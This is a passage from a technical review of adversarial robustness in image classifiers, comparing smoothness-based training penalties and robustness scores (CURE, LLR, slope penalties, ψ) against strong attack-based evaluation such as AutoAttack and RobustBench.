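The ratio can differ greatly between networks with the same architecture and similar test accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.99 for one such network, trained with batches of 2,048 images, and 0.007 for another, trained with batches of 128. The second network kept more accuracy under every attack tested. Across 947 networks of three architectures on three datasets, a lower ratio usually went with higher accuracy under 20-step PGD. Those networks were snapshots from at most 180 training runs, so the 947 results are not independent.

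Park and colleagues also checked why attacks on the low-ratio network failed and found that the gradient was zero for some images, which suggests gradient masking. Their other explanation was that the output weights for different classes pointed in similar directions, so an attack tended to move all the logits together without changing the ranking of the classes.

They then trained networks to pull each image's features towards its class centre and matching sign pattern, without using adversarial examples.

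| CIFAR-10 network | Training | PRS ratio | Accuracy under PGD | Ordinary accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNN-6 | ordinary | 0.101 | 38.8% | 77.9% |
| CNN-6 | adversarial | 0.099 | 53.8% | 70.7% |
| CNN-6 | PRS penalty | 0.017 | 54.5% | 80.4% |
| VGG-16 | ordinary | 0.115 | 39.9% | 80.3% |
| VGG-16 | adversarial | 0.069 | 58.2% | 75.2% |
| VGG-16 | PRS penalty | 0.031 | 61.1% | 79.1% |

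In the reported results, the penalty gives as much robustness as adversarial training while losing much less accuracy on clean images, but the PGD attack was probably too weak to support this comparison. The ordinarily trained networks kept almost 40% accuracy under the attack, whereas other researchers' undefended CIFAR-10 networks kept essentially none at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. The penalty also encourages the kind of clustering that gave no protection in the experiments of Su and colleagues.

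The CNN-6 rows show another weakness of the PRS ratio, which barely changed when adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by 15 points. *On the Relationship between Populated Regions and Adversarial Robustness*, a later version published in 2025 by the four original researchers and two new co-authors, still reports a strong relationship between a low ratio and robustness.

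## Training networks to be smooth as a test of the metric

Researchers can test whether smoothness causes robustness or merely accompanies it by rewarding smoothness during training, preferably without adversarial examples, and then attacking the network. If smoothness is the cause, the network should withstand strong attacks.

This test is weak because a score used as a training target can improve without the property it stands for. For example, a network can reduce a penalty on slope by shrinking its logits, which doesn't move the decision boundary. The cross-entropy loss discourages this, since halving the logits of the cat picture from the first section raises its loss from 0.24 to 0.53, but a heavy enough penalty can outweigh that increase. If the penalty is on the gradient of the loss, the network can reduce it by making its logits very large, which makes that gradient vanish. A better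 score at the end of training therefore proves little until someone attacks the network with a method strong enough to get past masked gradients.

### Penalising the slope

Yu and colleagues based a training method on the slope term of their 2018 indicator. They left out the curvature term because they had no efficient way to compute the Hessian's eigenvalues during training. Their network minimises

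$$L(x) + c\,\|\nabla_x S(x)\|,$$

where L is the cross-entropy loss, S is the decision function and c sets the weight of the penalty. Each training step needs an extra backward pass to find out how the slope depends on the weights, so an epoch took 2.1 times as long as in ordinary training.

The table shows their CIFAR-10 results under an attack with the Carlini-Wagner loss. "Min-max" is the PGD-based adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues.

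| Training | Unaltered images | 3/255 | 6/255 | 9/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 87.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Penalty on the slope of the loss | 86.2% | 2.1% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Penalty on the slope of S | 84.2% | 53.7% | 29.8% | 20.1% |
| Penalty on the slope of S, plus simple adversarial training | 83.1% | 60.5% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| Min-max adversarial training | 79.4% | 62.9% | 48.5% | 40.7% |

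The penalty on S clearly helps, but the benefit shrinks as the budget grows. At 3/255 the network reaches 85% of the accuracy of min-max training, but at 9/255 it reaches only half. Yu and colleagues explain that the penalty relies on a Taylor approximation, which holds only near the image. The attack was also weak. It took ten steps of one brightness level each, so at 9/255 it could barely reach the edge of the budget, and the true accuracy there is probably below 20.1%.

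They thought penalizing the slope of the loss worked poorly because softmax makes the gradient small before the penalty has any effect. But in the tests described in earlier sections, networks trained with that kind of penalty had accuracies of 16% to 21% at 8/255, so poor tuning may be part of the reason.

On MNIST, the penalty improved the indicator more than it improved robustness. It reduced the average slope about tenfold and the Hessian norm about threefold. Min-max training had produced similar reductions in the network used to support the indicator, and that network kept about 88% accuracy at a budget of 0.3. The network trained with the penalty kept 26.7% under an iterated version of FGSM. The two comparisons used different ordinary networks as baselines, so the final slopes may not be equal, but the improvement in the indicator is a poor guide to the size of the gain in robustness.

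Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, penalised the slopes of all the logits together. Their quantity is the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian J, which is the square root of the sum of all its squared entries. The gradient of a difference between two logits is at most √2 times as long as this norm. If the network is roughly linear near the image, the distance to the boundary is therefore at least about

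$$\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{2}\,\|J\|_F},$$

where γ is the margin. A margin of 1.5 and a norm of 3 give a distance of at least 0.35.

On MNIST, the penalty reduced the average norm from 0.14 to 0.0315, a factor of 4.4. If the margins had stayed the same, the bound would have grown by the same factor. But the change DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly steps to where a linear approximation places the boundary, needed grew only from 20.7% to 34.2% of the image's length, a factor of 1.7. Most likely, the margins shrank too, as they do when a network scales down its logits.

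On CIFAR-10, the DeepFool distance rose from 1.2% to 3.4% of the image's norm. Jakubovitz and Giryes also tested FGSM and an attack that changes a few pixels at a time, but not PGD, so their experiments don't show whether the gains would hold against a stronger attack.

The best evidence for slope penalties came six years later, when Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, 2024) trained ImageNet classifiers on unaltered images only, penalizing the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient. They tested the networks with AutoAttack at 4/255.

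| Network | Training | Unaltered images | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swin transformer | slope penalty | 77.8% | 51.6% |
| Swin transformer | adversarial | 77.2% | 56.1% |
| ResNet-50 with GeLU | slope penalty | 60.3% | 30.0% |
| ResNet-50 with GeLU | adversarial | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | slope penalty | 16.9% | 6.8% |
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | adversarial | 59.5% | 31.6% |

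An ordinarily trained Swin transformer, a modern type of image classifier, scored 0% under the same attack. The slope penalty achieved over 90% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training with about 63% of the computation. The gap between the two methods again grew with the attack budget, from 0.4 points at 1/255 to 4.5 points at 4/255.

The penalty worked only with smooth activations such as GeLU, a rounded version of ReLU. With ReLU, the slope jumps at every kink, so gradient descent can't reliably reduce it. The ReLU network failed even on unaltered images, which suggests that training failed, not that attacks could still fool a smooth network. Earlier disappointing results with slope penalties may therefore be partly due to ReLU.

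Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also trained a network with a penalty that ignores the size of the gradient and is lower when the gradient follows the edges in the image, as it does in robust networks. This network had 35.0% accuracy under AutoAttack. But a gradient that resembles an image doesn't guarantee robustness. Chan and colleagues had trained a CIFAR-10 network to have such gradients and reported 15.5% accuracy under attack, but its accuracy fell to 0.26% under AutoAttack.

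### Penalising curvature

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues designed their curvature penalty, CURE, to test whether the lower curvature of adversarially trained networks causes their robustness or is a by-product. Their bounds, described earlier, make it plausible that lower curvature is the cause, because the lower bound on the distance to the boundary grows as curvature falls. But reducing curvature can raise that bound only up to a limit set by the slope.

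Computing the full Hessian would be too slow, so CURE estimates the curvature in one direction:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the image.
2. Take the sign of each entry and scale the result to length one. This gives a direction z, along which the curvature is usually high.
3. Move the image a distance h along z and compute the gradient again.
4. Penalise the squared length of the difference between the two gradients, ‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖².

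If the gradient is (2, 1) at the image and (2.5, 0) after the step, the penalty is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. On a linear surface it would be zero.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned ordinary networks for 20 epochs, raising h from 0 to 1.5 during the first five. They state that pixel values ran from 0 to 255, but on that scale a step of h = 1.5 would change each value by only 0.03. On a scale from 0 to 1, it would change each value by about 7/255, close to the 8/255 budget of their attack. The second scale seems more likely, and it would mean that CURE compares the gradient at the image with the gradient at a one-step FGSM example.

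Under 20-step PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with CURE kept 36.3% accuracy, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. A WideResNet kept 41.4% with CURE and 45.8% with adversarial training. Ordinary networks scored 0%. CURE also lowered the WideResNet's accuracy on unperturbed images from 94.6% to 83.1%. On SVHN at 12/255, CURE reached 28.4%, compared with a published 33% for adversarial training.

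Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also looked for gradient masking. With 100 steps of PGD, the WideResNet's accuracy fell only to 41.1%, and an attack that doesn't use gradients left it at 44.5%. The robustness is therefore real, although somewhat lower than with adversarial training. They concluded that the fall in curvature is "not a mere by-product" of adversarial training but drives the robustness.

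That conclusion doesn't quite follow, because the curvature of the loss depends on the slope of the logits. In a linear two-class classifier, S has no curvature, but the loss has a curvature of p(1 − p)b² along the gradient, where p is the probability of the true class and b is the slope of S. With p = 0.8, the curvature of the loss is 0.64 when b = 2 and 2.56 when b = 4. Penalizing the curvature of the loss therefore partly penalizes slope, and we can't tell from CURE alone which of the two matters.

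### Penalising departures from a straight line

Qin and colleagues approached the problem through gradient masking. Their local linearity regularisation (LLR) searches the whole budget for the point where the loss differs most from what the gradient at the image predicts:

$$E(x) = \max_{\delta}\left|L(x+\delta) - L(x) - \delta^\top \nabla L(x)\right|.$$

Suppose the loss is 0.2 at the image, the gradient predicts 0.5 at some altered image, and the actual loss there is 1.4, so the error is 0.9. The rise in loss at any point within the budget is at most the rise the gradient predicts plus E. LLR therefore penalises both E and the predicted change in loss at the point where the search found the largest error.

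They proved that, to a good approximation, the predicted change must also be small when E is small. For cross-entropy, it can't exceed about √(2E/p), which is 0.16 when p = 0.8 and E = 0.01. As with CURE, this is because a steep classifier can't have a nearly linear cross-entropy loss unless it is already very confident.

In their most informative experiment, Qin and colleagues varied the number of attack steps used in adversarial training. With one or two PGD steps per image, E grew to around 10 and accuracy under their strongest attack was 0%. With four or more steps, E stayed around 0.1 and accuracy was about 46%. The networks trained with one or two steps had learned a jagged surface on which a short attack fails but a longer one succeeds. When the researchers kept the two-step search but used it to minimise E, the surface stayed smooth and accuracy rose to 44.5%. This is direct evidence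 that rewarding linearity prevents gradient masking and produces real robustness.

The main comparison on CIFAR-10 used a wide residual network with softplus, another smooth version of ReLU. Under a weak attack, adversarial training gave higher accuracy than LLR, 56.8% to 54.2%. Under the strongest attack, which tried every wrong class in turn, LLR was ahead, 51.1% to 48.8%, so testing with only the weak attack would have ranked the two methods incorrectly.

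On ImageNet at 4/255, LLR reached 47.0% accuracy, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training, and training took 7 hours instead of 36. But at 16/255, LLR's accuracy was only 6.1%, no better than adversarial training's, and its accuracy on unaltered images was 51.2%, compared with 64.1% for adversarial training. Enforcing a linear approximation over such a large region seems to reduce accuracy too much.

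### Separating slope from curvature

*Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2022) came closest to changing curvature without changing slope. It measured normalised curvature, the norm of the loss's Hessian divided by the norm of its gradient. Multiplying a function by a constant leaves this ratio unchanged, so a network can't lower it just by making its gradients smaller everywhere.

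They didn't penalise the ratio at individual images. Instead, they proved an upper limit for the whole input space that depends on the curvature and slope of each layer. Linear layers have no curvature, so all the bending comes from the activations. Their networks use

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{1+e^{\beta x}}{2},$$

which is almost a straight line when β is small and approaches ReLU when β is large. The network learns a β for each activation layer, and the penalty keeps these values low. The method also fixes the norms of most linear layers at 1 and penalises the slopes of the rest.

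The table shows ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. The last two columns give accuracy under PGD for ℓ2 budgets of 0.1 and 0.2.

| Training | Slope of the loss | Normalised curvature | Accuracy at 0.1 | Accuracy at 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 19.7 | 271 | 37.6% | 16.1% |
| Low curvature | 22.0 | 70 | 39.7% | 17.7% |
| Slope penalty | 8.9 | 89 | 61.1% | 38.1% |
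| CURE | 8.9 | 116 | 61.3% | 39.0% |
| Low curvature and slope penalty | 9.9 | 25 | 63.4% | 42.7% |
| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 64 | 64.7% | 45.0% |

Reducing curvature to about a quarter while the slope stayed high gained only two points at either budget, so low curvature alone helps very little here. The slope penalty gained over 20 points, although it also lowered the curvature.

The networks trained with CURE and with the slope penalty ended with the same slope and almost the same accuracy, even though the CURE network was more curved. This suggests that CURE works largely by reducing slope, contrary to the explanation given by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues.

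Curvature matters once the slope is low. Adding the low-curvature method to the slope penalty raised accuracy by 0.8 points at a budget of 0.05, 2.3 points at 0.1 and 4.6 points at 0.2. The second-order formula predicts this pattern because the effect of curvature grows with the square of the distance. The pattern also fits the results of Yu and colleagues, whose penalty controlled only slope and did comparatively worse as the budget grew.

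These budgets are very small. Evaluations on CIFAR-10 commonly use an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and these results don't show whether the combined method would match adversarial training there. Srinivas and colleagues also report that gradients were more than ten times larger on test images than on training images, even with the slope penalty. A network can thus learn to be flat mainly at the points where training measures its slope. Normalised curvature differed by at most 15% between training and test images.

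### Which gains survived

In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) retested published networks with AutoAttack, which provided a common test for some of these methods. The networks included these four for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Network | Originally reported | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CURE, ResNet-18 | 36.3% | 33.7% |
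| CURE, WideResNet | 41.4% | 38.5% |
| LLR | 52.81% | 52.84% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.0% | 44.0% |

CURE kept most of its robustness in this test, and LLR kept all of it. CURE lost no more than adversarial training did, while several other defences lost over 30 points. Networks trained to be smooth at the scale of the attack can therefore be truly robust, and their original test results can be fairly accurate.

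LLR's lead over adversarial training was less durable. In the same test, an improved version of adversarial training by Rice and colleagues scored 53.4%. Details of training can also matter more than the choice of penalty. When Qin and colleagues retrained CURE with softplus and a different learning-rate schedule, it reached 45.4% accuracy under their strongest attack, compared with 37.6% for the published network. This 7.8-point difference is more than twice the 3.4-point gap between their own versions of CURE and adversarial training.

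Researchers have since used local linearity more to aid adversarial training than to replace it. One-step adversarial training takes little compute but is prone to catastrophic overfitting, in which the network resists one-step attacks but fails against longer ones. According to *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024), encouraging local linearity improves robustness at large perturbation budgets but takes some extra compute. One such method, GradAlign, trains the network so that its gradient at an image points in the same direction as its gradient at a randomly altered copy.

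A newer method, ELLE, computes its penalty without input gradients. As *SORA* (2026) describes it, ELLE picks two random points within the budget and a third on the line between them, then penalises the squared difference between the loss at the third point and the value given by linear interpolation between the losses at the first two. If the loss is 0.2 and 0.6 at the ends and 0.9 halfway, the penalty is (0.9 − 0.4)² = 0.25. Computing the penalty takes three forward passes.

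Making a network smoother doesn't always make it more robust, even in combination with adversarial training. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) varied how sharply the activations bend in adversarially trained networks. Accuracy under AutoAttack was highest when the activation's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10, and fell on both sides of that range. They argue that activations that bend too little limit what the network can learn. They attribute the decline at high values to sharper curvature of the loss with respect to the weights, so the result doesn't identify an ideal curvature in input space. They trained only one network per setting, but the pattern held for two architectures, two datasets and three forms of adversarial training.

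*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) replaces the attack with a penalty on a fixed set of input directions. For inputs with 784 coordinates, seven directions accounted for much of the vulnerability. Removing the components along these directions from adversarial changes eliminated about two thirds of the changes' effect, while doing the same for seven random directions did almost nothing. Adversarial examples made for other networks were much less effective against the resulting network than examples made for it directly, which suggests that its gradients are usable. Multi-step adversarial training was still substantially better at large budgets.

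## How well smoothness scores rank models compared with strong attacks

When Yu and colleagues proposed ψ in 2019, they compared it with individual attacks whose results depended heavily on their settings. Testing by attack has since become much more reliable, so a smoothness score now has to rank networks about as well as a strong set of attacks does, or offer another advantage over them, such as speed.

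### Better attacks

AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as correctly classified only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD with an automatic step size (APGD), one using cross-entropy and the other a loss based on differences between logits. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that reaches the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and needs no gradients. Croce and Hein fixed all the settings in advance, so a tester chooses only the norm and the maximum perturbation size.

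Researchers found that attacks with similar overall results often succeed on different images. Suppose one attack fools a model on images 1 to 4 out of ten, and another fools it on images 3 to 6. The model's accuracy is 60% against each attack alone, but 40% if it must classify an image correctly under both attacks.

The logit-based loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), is −S divided by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. For the cat picture, with logits of 4.0, 2.5 and 1.0, S is 1.5 and the gap is 3.0, so the loss is −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change this value, so the loss avoids the saturated softmax that made PGD fail on distilled networks. Adding 100 to every logit doesn't change it either, unlike ψ, which still depends on such shifts.

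RobustBench is a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. Its documentation, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench* page, includes a demonstration with 50 CIFAR-10 images. The defended network classified 46 images correctly before any attack. PGD left 29 correct, APGD with cross-entropy left 27, and adding APGD with the DLR loss left 26.

No fixed set of attacks works on every defence, so RobustBench restricts which networks it accepts. A network must generally have non-zero gradients, give the same output every time for a given image, and classify an image without running an optimisation loop. These rules exclude many of the defences that mask gradients. RobustBench also invites attacks designed for a particular network, and its leaderboard shows the best known accuracy beside the AutoAttack result, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022)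 describes.

The table shows averages for 186 RobustBench networks, calculated in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). It also shows the best results in RobustBench's own tables as of March 2025.

| Test | Networks | Mean accuracy, unaltered images | Mean accuracy under attack | Best accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 85.0% |
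| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 42.7% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 59.7% |

On unaltered images, the defended networks were on average 3.5 to 17.5 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. Accuracy under attack reflects this loss, but ψ doesn't.

### Where AutoAttack is still too optimistic

Bunzel gives a higher record for CIFAR-10, 75.28%, from a network modified with *MeanSparse* (2024), which suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features. The MeanSparse paper reports the same figure as an improvement on the unmodified network's 73.71%, but RobustBench's March 2025 tables list the modified network at 73.10%. The tables contain six MeanSparse networks, and each scores 0.3 to 2.1 points lower than what appears to be its unmodified version.

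The most likely explanation is that RobustBench lists the best known accuracy and that someone found a better attack on these networks than AutoAttack. Suppressing small variations flattens a network at small scales, as in Goodfellow's staircase, which can deprive an attack of useful gradients. If that happened here, a slope score would probably have improved too, and a tester using it to check AutoAttack would have got the same wrong answer from both.

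According to *Auto-ART*, an attack designed for networks where one part of the loss dominates the gradient did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended networks.

Published evaluations can be much further off when nobody adapts the attack to the defence. According to *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), a defence called SABRE was claimed to reduce the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11%. It was also claimed to be more accurate under attack than without one, which should have raised suspicion. In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini (2024) reported that the evaluation code contained a bug and that changing one line reduced the accuracy to 0%.

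Some networks need an adapted attack even though nobody intended to mask their gradients. Spiking neural networks, for example, have units that either fire or don't, so their true gradients are of little use. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks* replaces each unit's abrupt switch with a smooth curve when computing gradients and adjusts the curve's shape to the inputs during the attack.

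### What a high correlation can hide

To show that a score works, researchers usually report its correlation with accuracy under attack. The correlation can be high even if the score does nothing but tell adversarially trained networks from ordinary ones. Here is an invented example with four networks of each kind:

| Network | Training | Accuracy under attack | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | ordinary | 0% | 62 |
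| B | ordinary | 1% | 66 |
| C | ordinary | 2% | 60 |
| D | ordinary | 3% | 64 |
| E | adversarial | 44% | 152 |
| F | adversarial | 47% | 156 |
| G | adversarial | 50% | 150 |
| H | adversarial | 53% | 154 |

Within each group, the correlation between score and accuracy is exactly zero. Across all eight networks, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation is 0.99, but anyone who knows how the networks were trained can already tell the groups apart. Someone using the score to choose the best of the four robust networks would pick F, which is six points less accurate than H.

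Rank correlations are less misleading. Kendall's τ is the share of network pairs that the score puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. Of the 28 pairs in the example, the score correctly orders all 16 that have one network from each group and 6 of the 12 within a group. τ is therefore (22 − 6)/28, or 0.57, which still looks fairly good. A useful evaluation therefore also reports τ within each group.

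This problem affects several results from earlier sections. Both ψ and boundary curvature clearly separated ordinary networks from defended ones, but they ranked the defended networks much less reliably.

Pooling networks with different architectures can also hide a real relationship. Larger architectures have larger weights, so a score based on weight size may rank networks well within each architecture but badly across architectures. Statisticians call it Simpson's paradox when a correlation reverses after groups are combined.

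### A test with 1,344 networks

*Fantastic Robustness Measures* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) is the largest comparison of such measures. It uses 1,344 CIFAR-10 networks, covering every combination of eight training choices: architecture (three options), training method (ordinary training, adversarial training, TRADES or a related method called MART), number of attack steps in training, optimiser, batch size, data augmentation, extra data and early stopping.

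They calculated 17 measures on the training images, and eight of these again on attacked training images. They attacked each network with ten steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255. They mainly studied the robust generalisation gap, which is accuracy under attack on training images minus accuracy under attack on test images. They also reported correlations with test accuracy under attack, which is what a robustness score should predict. The table gives Kendall's τ for both. The last column covers only networks whose average cross-entropy loss on attacked training images was at most 1.5.

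| Measure | Test accuracy under attack | Gap | Gap, low-loss networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest KL divergence found within the budget | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.31 |
| Local slope, as defined by Yang and colleagues | −0.40 | −0.23 | 0.04 |
| Slope of the loss at the image | −0.17 | −0.42 | −0.63 |
| Boundary thickness | 0.32 | −0.02 | −0.50 |
| Sharpness in weight space | 0.18 | −0.07 | −0.26 |
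| Sharpness in weight space, attacked images | −0.42 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Average margin in probability | −0.14 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| Average margin in probability, attacked images | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The first row is the closest thing to a large independent test of ψ, which is one divided by a similar divergence. A τ of −0.45 means that the network with the more stable output was more robust in about 73% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Ranking by local slope gave the correct order for 70% of pairs, and ranking by boundary thickness did so for 66%. These scores contain information about robustness, but they often misrank which of two networks is more robust.

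The margin on attacked images did better, ordering 80% of pairs correctly. But computing it requires attacking the training images, so it is close to an ordinary attack-based test. Average sharpness in weight space, computed without an attack, even correlated slightly in the wrong direction, since sharper networks tended to be more robust.

The stability measure worked best when two networks differed only in whether training used one attack step or ten, ranking about 97% of these pairs correctly. These differences were the easiest to see because they are often huge, since one-step training can collapse completely, as the previous section described. When the networks differed only in data augmentation, the measure ranked about 68% of pairs correctly.

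Comparing only networks with the same training method hardly changed the average correlation (−0.47). Comparing only networks with the same number of attack steps weakened it to −0.29, with wide variation between groups, so the correlation must have been close to zero, or even positive, in at least one group. The correlation for local slope stayed stronger, averaging −0.40.

Kim and colleagues also used linear formulas to predict test accuracy under attack, apparently using only the low-loss networks. Each formula combined the loss on attacked training images with one other measure. The formula with KL divergence explained 13% of the variation in accuracy, the one with local slope 16%, and the one with boundary thickness 20%. The best result, 48%, came from a measure of how much random change to the weights a network tolerates before it makes more errors on attacked images. So once the obviously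 fragile networks are excluded, the smoothness scores are little help in identifying which of the others is most robust.

Kim and colleagues calculated every measure on training images, which may make the smoothness scores look worse than they are. A network that has memorised its training images can be very stable around them and unstable elsewhere, so scores calculated on test images might rank networks better. Another limitation is that PGD with ten steps is a fairly weak attack, though on 30 RobustBench networks the gaps under PGD and AutoAttack agreed closely, with two exceptions.

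### Predicting the gap is a different task

A small gap between training and test accuracy under attack doesn't mean that a network is robust. For example, a network with 95% accuracy on training images and 50% on test images has a gap of 45 points. Another with 40% and 38% has a gap of only 2 points, but it is less robust on new images.

This difference matters most for the slope of the loss, which Kim and colleagues found to be the most consistent predictor of the gap. Networks with a steeper loss tended to have smaller gaps, probably because a network that fits its training images too closely has almost no loss on them, and therefore almost no slope. The result held across more than 100 RobustBench networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. It doesn't support using a low slope as a sign of robustness, and the slope's correlation with test accuracy under attack was only −0.17.

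Conclusions about a measure can depend on which networks are compared, as they did for boundary thickness. Yang, Khanna and colleagues had found that networks with thicker boundaries had smaller gaps. This link held for adversarial training but disappeared when Kim and colleagues included TRADES, MART and ordinary training. Kim and colleagues warn against claiming that one network is better than another because it scores better on some measure.

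Studies of generalisation without attacks have reached similar conclusions. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested 24 measures and found that none worked in every setting and that averages hid many of the failures. *Position* (2025) advises checking whether a measure stays stable under small training changes that barely affect a network's accuracy.

*Auto-ART* reports a more favourable result, a τ of 0.82 between the class-separation score RDI and AutoAttack on ten networks. This means that 41 of the 45 pairs of networks are in the same order under both measures. But ten networks are far fewer than 1,344, and RDI doesn't measure smoothness.

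### Cost and errors

The table compares AutoAttack with three of the scores as measuring instruments.

| | AutoAttack | ψ | CLEVER | RDI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choices that affect the result | norm and budget | norm, budget and search settings | norm, sampling radius and number of samples | layer and test images |
| Work per image | up to several thousand passes | similar to PGD | at least 50,000 gradients per rival class | one pass |
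| If the search misses the worst point | accuracy too high | score too high | score usually too high | no search |
| If gradients of the logits vanish | Square Attack may still succeed | score too high | score too high | no direct effect |

The best argument for a score that is quick to compute is the time it saves. AutoAttack took Kim and colleagues ten minutes per batch for a large network. They estimated that attacking all their networks on the training and test images would take at least a year on six graphics cards. But testing a single network on 1,000 images would take only about 80 minutes at ten minutes per batch, if a batch has 128 images. A score could still save time by narrowing down hundreds of candidates before the attacks begin. ψ and CLEVER would help little here, because they need a search or a large number of gradients themselves.

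Some of these errors are also easier to correct than others. Adding another attack can only lower the measured accuracy, so the result moves towards the true value as attacks improve. A better search also brings ψ closer to its true value, but even the true value doesn't determine how many images an attacker can make the network misclassify. RDI has no search to improve, so more computation won't correct a wrong ranking.

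### Robust to which changes?

Even a perfect measurement of robustness to one kind of change may do little to predict robustness to another. RobustBench's documentation reports that an ordinary network correctly classified 74.4% of CIFAR-10 images under heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained networks classified only 22.0% to 38.8% correctly. Adversarial training does help, though, when results are averaged over many kinds of corruption.

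Buzhinsky and colleagues studied changes that alter what an image shows. They used generative models, which turn a short list of numbers, the latent code, into an image. A small change to the code might alter the shape of an object instead of adding faint noise. They used a version of PGD to change the code, with a limit on how improbable the change could be, and checked whether the classifier still recognised the resulting image.

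One study tested five classifiers on each of three tasks. Robustness to changes in the latent code correlated with accuracy on unaltered images, but not with conventional adversarial robustness. Still, fooling a conventionally robust network required latent changes that altered the image more, both in pixel values and in appearance.

A low slope with respect to pixels can't rule out failures caused by small changes to the latent code. Suppose S is 1 at an image and its slope is 0.1 everywhere nearby. Changing the pixels by a length of 0.5 lowers S by at most 0.05. But if a small change to the latent code moves the image by a length of 20, S can fall by 2, which is enough to change the prediction. A score for this kind of robustness would have to measure the slope with respect to the latent code.

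Probabilistic robustness is the probability that the prediction stays correct under a random change, whereas adversarial robustness depends on the worst change. Consider a CIFAR-10 image 0.1 away from a flat boundary, which is about the average distance for an ordinary network. An attack can cross the boundary with a change of length 0.1, but a random change of length 1.74, the largest that a budget of 8/255 allows, crosses it only about once in 1,400 tries. The image's probabilistic robustness is therefore above 99.9%, even though the image is not adversarially robust at this budget.

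*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods on adversarial and probabilistic robustness, using 229 networks and seven datasets. Adversarial training usually improved both. Methods designed for probabilistic robustness kept more accuracy on unaltered images and had smaller gaps between training and test results, but protected less against attacks. A smooth surface might help with both kinds of robustness, but the ranking of two networks can still depend on which kind is measured.

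*Auto-ART* describes a benchmark that tested 16 networks against nine attacks at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the most damaging attack, the networks did worse than random guessing, even where their average robustness had improved.

### Use in benchmarks and standards

None of the robustness benchmarks discussed here ranks networks by a smoothness score. RobustBench uses accuracy under attack. *PRBench* also uses accuracy under random changes, accuracy on unaltered images, generalisation error and training time. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox includes CLEVER and loss sensitivity, but their inclusion doesn't make them standard measures.

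*Auto-ART* comes closest to giving an alternative score an official role. It runs RDI and a check for gradient masking before attacks that need more computation, and maps its results to the risk management framework of the US standards institute NIST and to the European Union's AI Act. This mapping is the software's own and doesn't show that either document requires RDI. The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 is instead based on formal methods, which try to prove that a network's output behaves as required for every input in a given region.
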